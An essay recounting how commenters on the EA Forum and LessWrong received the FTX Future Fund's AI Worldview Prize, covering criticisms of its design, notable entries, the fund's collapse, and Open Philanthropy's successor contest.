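Most people who commented on the prize liked the idea but thought some part of the design would keep the best arguments away. The FTX Future Fund's announcement drew 255 points and 124 comments on the EA Forum, and a weekly digest supported by Rethink Priorities listed it first among that week's top readings from the EA Forum and LessWrong. Michael Dickens wrote within hours that the contest was an excellent idea and that large organizations should do more things like it. Greg Colbourn asked whether it was the largest sum ever offered for a piece of writing, and nobody in the thread named a larger one.

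Much of the criticism came because Beckstead asked for it. About eight hours after the launch, he invited readers to write "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. He asked them to complete a sentence about what the fund could have done differently to receive entries that changed its mind. He promised to fix what he could when a suggestion was compelling and simple.

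### Unclear cruxes

Oliver Habryka, who ran LessWrong, got stuck while writing a case that the risk from AI was higher than 15%. He assumed that Beckstead had already read most of the same arguments, so some other belief had to explain their disagreement, and he did not know which. Beckstead pointed him back to Carlsmith's premises and added that an entrant could instead propose different premises, with probabilities that led to a conclusion.

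That gave entrants a structure to work with, but it didn't satisfy everyone. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, wanted to know what actually drove Beckstead's probabilities, which might not be the reasons Beckstead thought would convince others. Zach Stein-Perlman believed there were decisive reasons to expect a higher risk and an earlier AGI. When Michael St. Jules asked why he couldn't write them down, Stein-Perlman replied that he would mostly be pointing to arguments Beckstead already knew and found less persuasive than he did, and would have to guess at every reason they disagreed.

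Yonatan Cale worried that entrants might all guess wrong and attack arguments the fund did not rely on. Nobody would then win the $1.5 million, and the fund would take this as strong evidence that it had been right. Cale thought humanity was "almost certainly doomed", putting the chance at perhaps 80% or more, and offered $100 to anyone who could bring his estimate down to the fund's.

Those complaints came from people who thought the fund was not worried enough. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made a similar complaint from the sceptical side. Open Philanthropy had already paid experts to review the reports Beckstead cited, and several reviewers had objected, but the people who relied on the reports had not changed their minds. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had written that he believed the overall case more strongly after the reviews than before.

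Some reviewers objected to Davidson's calculation of when AGI might arrive. Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser found its single figure too precise for such a vague question, and Joseph Halpern was uncomfortable with using one probability measure at all. Others objected to a second report by Davidson, on whether AI could push world economic growth to 30% a year. Of the three academic economists who read the final version, Ben Jones thought such growth very unlikely, Dietrich Vollrath put the probability at about zero, and Paul Gaggl accepted that it could happen but doubted that it would last. The two reviewers who found little to dispute were the forecaster Ege Erdil and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was working for the fund by the time of the contest.

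The blogger nostalgebraist argued that experts would be more willing to enter if the fund gave an example of a critical review that had changed the mind of someone who now worked there, or explained why these reviews hadn't changed their minds. Without that, an entrant was "shooting in the dark". The blogger also expected the entries to underrepresent the people who disagreed most with the fund, because they had more premises to dispute and a smaller chance of winning, and so less reason to write.

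Davidson, who had published a response to every review, replied that nostalgebraist had made the reviews sound more hostile than they were. Halpern had called the work the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive. Hájek, Strasser and Halpern had criticized the form of the estimate without saying that it was too high or too low. Davidson agreed that Jones and Vollrath gave explosive growth much lower probabilities than he did, but said their reviews made it less likely that he had missed some large consideration. Colbourn added that Jones had cited little more than intuition, so a sceptical entrant ought to be able to do better.

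Davidson was right that a complaint about precision gives a funder no reason to move from 20% to 10%. But his reply did not address Hanson's doubt about the earliest dates, which applied directly to how Beckstead used the report, or give the example nostalgebraist had asked for.

### Arguments that could not win

Dickens pointed out that nobody could win by showing that the fund was working on the wrong parts of the AI problem. Beckstead defended the simpler questions and told him that the contest was an experiment and that the fund might run others if it went well.

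Before Beckstead replied, Dickens had added an example of what the simple questions left out. The good a grant does depends on both the size of a risk and the cost of reducing it. Dickens argued that moving the fund's 15% estimate to 1.5% would be very hard. Persuading the fund that making AI safe would cost ten times as much as it had assumed might be much easier and would also reduce the value of each dollar tenfold, but only the argument about the 15% could win $1.5 million.

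The commenter weeatquince listed more arguments that seemed ineligible: that another danger was more pressing, that the danger from AI would come from a world war, that nobody should base decisions on long-range forecasts, and that longtermism was false. If these were the strongest objections to the fund's work, the contest would miss them, and the fund might then decide that prizes did not work and never pay for them.

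David Johnston pointed out that two people can give the same probability for reasons that call for different actions, a difference the contest did not take into account. One might put the risk at 50% because they have no idea, while another might be half convinced by a theory that any sufficiently capable AI is fatal unless its makers have aligned it extremely well. Only the second person has a reason to try to stop AI development until people know more.

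Others complained that the prize rewarded forecasts when the field was short of solutions. A commenter named Emrik noted that a working, affordable method of aligning AI would have lowered the fund's 15% estimate, but feared that the contest would lead people who might have looked for one to forecast instead. After the fund's staff had resigned, Phil Goetz wrote that the fund had settled on one way of thinking about AI and "just wants help tweaking its Gantt chart".

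Beckstead replied at more length to a milder suggestion from a reader called Pablo, who proposed paying for arguments that made the fund more confident in its existing numbers. Pablo reasoned that a funder can reasonably spend more of its money now if it expects its beliefs to stay the same. Beckstead called the proposal reasonable but hard to explain simply. He also thought the best way to test his views was to see the best arguments against them, which the contest already paid for.

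### Paying for small shifts

Sempere objected to the thresholds. He wanted the fund to pay a fixed amount per bit of evidence, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. Under the published scheme, two entries that each moved the fund halfway to a threshold might earn nothing, or only the later one might be paid. Two good entries that pushed in opposite directions could cancel out and both earn nothing. An entrant who had found evidence on both sides also had a reason to publish only one side.

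Owen Cotton-Barratt answered that small shifts are worth far less to a funder than their size suggests, because the value grows roughly with the square of the shift. In his example, a funder considers early and late AGI equally likely and splits its budget equally between projects suited to each. Spending on either side has diminishing returns, and at this split the last dollar on each side does the same expected good.

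Now an argument raises the funder's probability of early AGI to 51%. The funder moves 1% of its budget to projects suited to early AGI and spends the rest as before. Because the two sides were so close, the money that moved does only about 1% more good, so the gain is 1% of 1%, or one ten-thousandth of the budget. If the argument had raised the probability to 60%, the funder would have moved 10% of the budget, and that money would have done about 10% more good. The gain would have been one hundredth of the budget, which is a hundred times as large for a shift ten times as large.

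Lukas Finnveden noted that the example assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of spending on one side does the same amount of good. On that assumption the expected benefit of putting a share *x* of the budget into early-AGI projects, when the probability of early AGI is *p*, is

*p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*),

which is highest when *x* = *p*. Moving from an equal split to 51% then gains about 0.0002, and moving to 60% about 0.02, if the last dollar's rate of return is applied to the whole budget. These are twice Cotton-Barratt's rough figures, but the ratio is still about a hundred.

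By the same rule, moving the fund from 15% to 14% would have been worth one sixty-fourth as much as moving it to 7%. If the larger move was worth $500,000, the smaller one was worth about $8,000. A move to 3% would have been worth a little over twice as much as a move to 7%, and the fund offered three times as much. (The rule is only approximate for shifts this large.)

Sempere accepted that big shifts might be much more valuable but still thought the fund should pay for information. Rewarding people for changing minds gives them a reason to argue selectively, however valuable the change is. Cotton-Barratt suggested basing the total payment on the combined shift from all entries and then dividing the credit, which would solve the problem of order. The fund's rules already allowed it to split credit and pay for intermediate shifts, but only at its discretion, so entrants could not know what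 a modest argument might earn.

Finnveden also noticed that an outsider may value small shifts more than the funder does. Someone who is sure the right figure is 60% will care most about the funder's first step up from 50%, because moving the first dollars corrects the worst misallocation and little is left to gain once the funder reaches 59%.

Jay Bailey, another commenter, worried that the money would bias entrants' beliefs, because a person who knows that 35% pays $500,000 and 30% may not is likely to find reasons for 35%. Bailey planned to write down his own probabilities before reading the fund's, and posted the three questions without the numbers so that others could do the same.

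### Who would enter, and who would read the entries

Linch, a commenter, thought three months was too short. Linch argued that the deadline suited people who already had an objection in mind or a draft, but that if the best objections were still confused or nobody had thought of them yet, people with jobs would need six months or a year. Linch thought this was less than 50% likely to be the reason if the contest failed, but more likely than the other explanations offered. Peter Wildeford suggested that the fund promise to rerun the contest if nobody won the top prizes.

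Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, thought the announcement would put off people outside the EA and LessWrong communities. It cited an essay built around the silly-sounding acronym PASTA and a very long report split across several Google Docs, and it used phrases such as "all of this AI stuff". Another reader pointed out that it never explained what a superforecaster was, so the panel meant to reassure outsiders might strike them as something FTX had made up. Guy Raveh doubted that an explanation would help, because he did not believe people could forecast reliably in fields they knew nothing about, and he expected other outsiders to feel the same.

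The philosopher David Thorstad was more concerned about the judges. He wrote that people in effective altruism tend to hold similar opinions on AI, and that it is hard to evaluate views radically different from one's own. He suggested choosing a superforecaster who was less worried about AI and making that person a full judge. Geoffrey Miller proposed well-known judges such as Elon Musk, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin or the psychologist Steven Pinker, mostly for the publicity.

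One commenter cited a recent Open Philanthropy contest for new causes to fund as evidence that the FTX Future Fund would overlook good work. Open Philanthropy had committed to reading every entry, and according to the commenter, half the winners had received almost no votes or comments on the forum. The Future Fund, which did not plan to read everything, could easily have missed them. The commenter asked that at least an intern skim each entry for ten minutes.

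The fund seems to have acted on one complaint. On 24 September Leon Lang wrote that it was a mistake to accept only work posted on the EA Forum, LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, because some people would not want to be publicly associated with those communities. Miller replied that votes and comments from the experts there would help the judges sort the entries. Lang then suggested keeping the forums as the normal route and adding a form. Two days later Raveh objected to Miller's argument, saying that the experts on those sites mostly shared the fund's views or were more pessimistic, and would bias the selection.

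The later version of the announcement has such a form. Beckstead probably added it in response to these comments, since his own list of possible mistakes had included the restriction to the three sites. One of the people who used it was Babu, whose *AI Predictions Future Fund AI Worldview Prize submission* predicted a surge in specialized AI models over the next five years. The fund posted a copy on the EA Forum in November, where it scored three points. The deadline stayed at three months, and the fund still did not promise to read everything.

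### The essays

LessWrong readers responded mainly to the essays and said little about the announcement. The site's list of posts with the prize tag contains no copy of the announcement, and a post called *Review of the Challenge* received five comments and a score of −14.

The pseudonymous author porby posted *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* on 28 September, five days after the launch, and said that the prize had prompted it. Porby argued that simple methods had already captured a surprising amount of intelligence, and estimated a 50% chance of AGI by about 2030. On 6 October Jacob Cannell compared the computation used to train artificial networks with what brains use to learn, and estimated roughly a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. Either view would have raised Beckstead's 20% estimate for AGI by 2043 above the 45% threshold if it had persuaded him.

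By contrast, Katja Grace's essay of 14 October listed gaps in the usual argument for catastrophe. She argued, for example, that very capable AI may not pursue goals single-mindedly, and that its values may differ from ours in ways that aren't fatal. On 25 October Steven Byrnes argued that even if careful developers built a safe AGI, they might be unable to stop a dangerous one built by somebody else. The tag alone does not prove that Cannell, Grace or Byrnes meant to compete, since it also appears on a post from two days before the contest opened.

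The votes supported the worry about relying on them, because the two sites scored the same essays very differently. Porby's essay scored 339 on LessWrong and 14 on the EA Forum, according to the EA Forum's list of tagged posts. A short essay by a user called cveres, explaining why he did not believe in AGI, scored −15 on LessWrong and 13 on the EA Forum. A staff member who followed only LessWrong would have had a quite different idea of which entries deserved attention from one who followed only the EA Forum. The best-received entry on the EA Forum was *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by a user called Froolow, with 111 points. Froolow argued that properly accounting for uncertainty in Carlsmith's premises makes a low level of risk much more likely than Carlsmith's headline figure suggests.

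### The end of the contest and its successor

On 11 November, six weeks before the deadline, a reader asked under the announcement whether anyone would still judge the entries, now that the fund's staff had resigned. The answer was in Beckstead's note at the top. Two days later Arel, a participant who had spent a couple of weeks on research and set aside five more, posted *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?* (2022). Some readers wanted another funder to take over. Others asked why the prize should come before the fund's other broken promises. One reply was that entrants had already done the work, whereas many grantees had not yet started theirs.

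On 21 November 2022, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) pre-announced a contest for 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2022). The post scored 291 points, more than the announcement of the original prize. Jason Schukraft, the organizer, confirmed in the comments that work published since 23 September would be eligible, so people could enter what they had written for the Future Fund.

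Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 for the new contest's six winning entries, less than half of a single $500,000 Future Fund prize. It also gave people more time. According to the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, entries could date from any time in a window of just over eight months ending on 31 May 2023, which was within the range Linch had asked for. The contest received 135 submissions.

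Two of the winners had been involved since the first contest. Froolow's essay won one of the third prizes. Zach Freitas-Groff had commented on the Future Fund's announcement, the day it was posted, that he was considering a project on historical comparisons for an AI takeover. He finished it and won a second prize. Open Philanthropy said its judges did not endorse everything in the winning entries, and had liked some for arguing clearly for conclusions the judges rejected. A prize in this contest therefore did not show that an entry had changed anyone's probability by a particular amount.

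Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, but that December it recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. The organizers had asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate the chances of various catastrophes and paid them to persuade one another. By the end, neither group had persuaded the other to change its estimates much. The typical superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the typical AI specialist put it at 3%.
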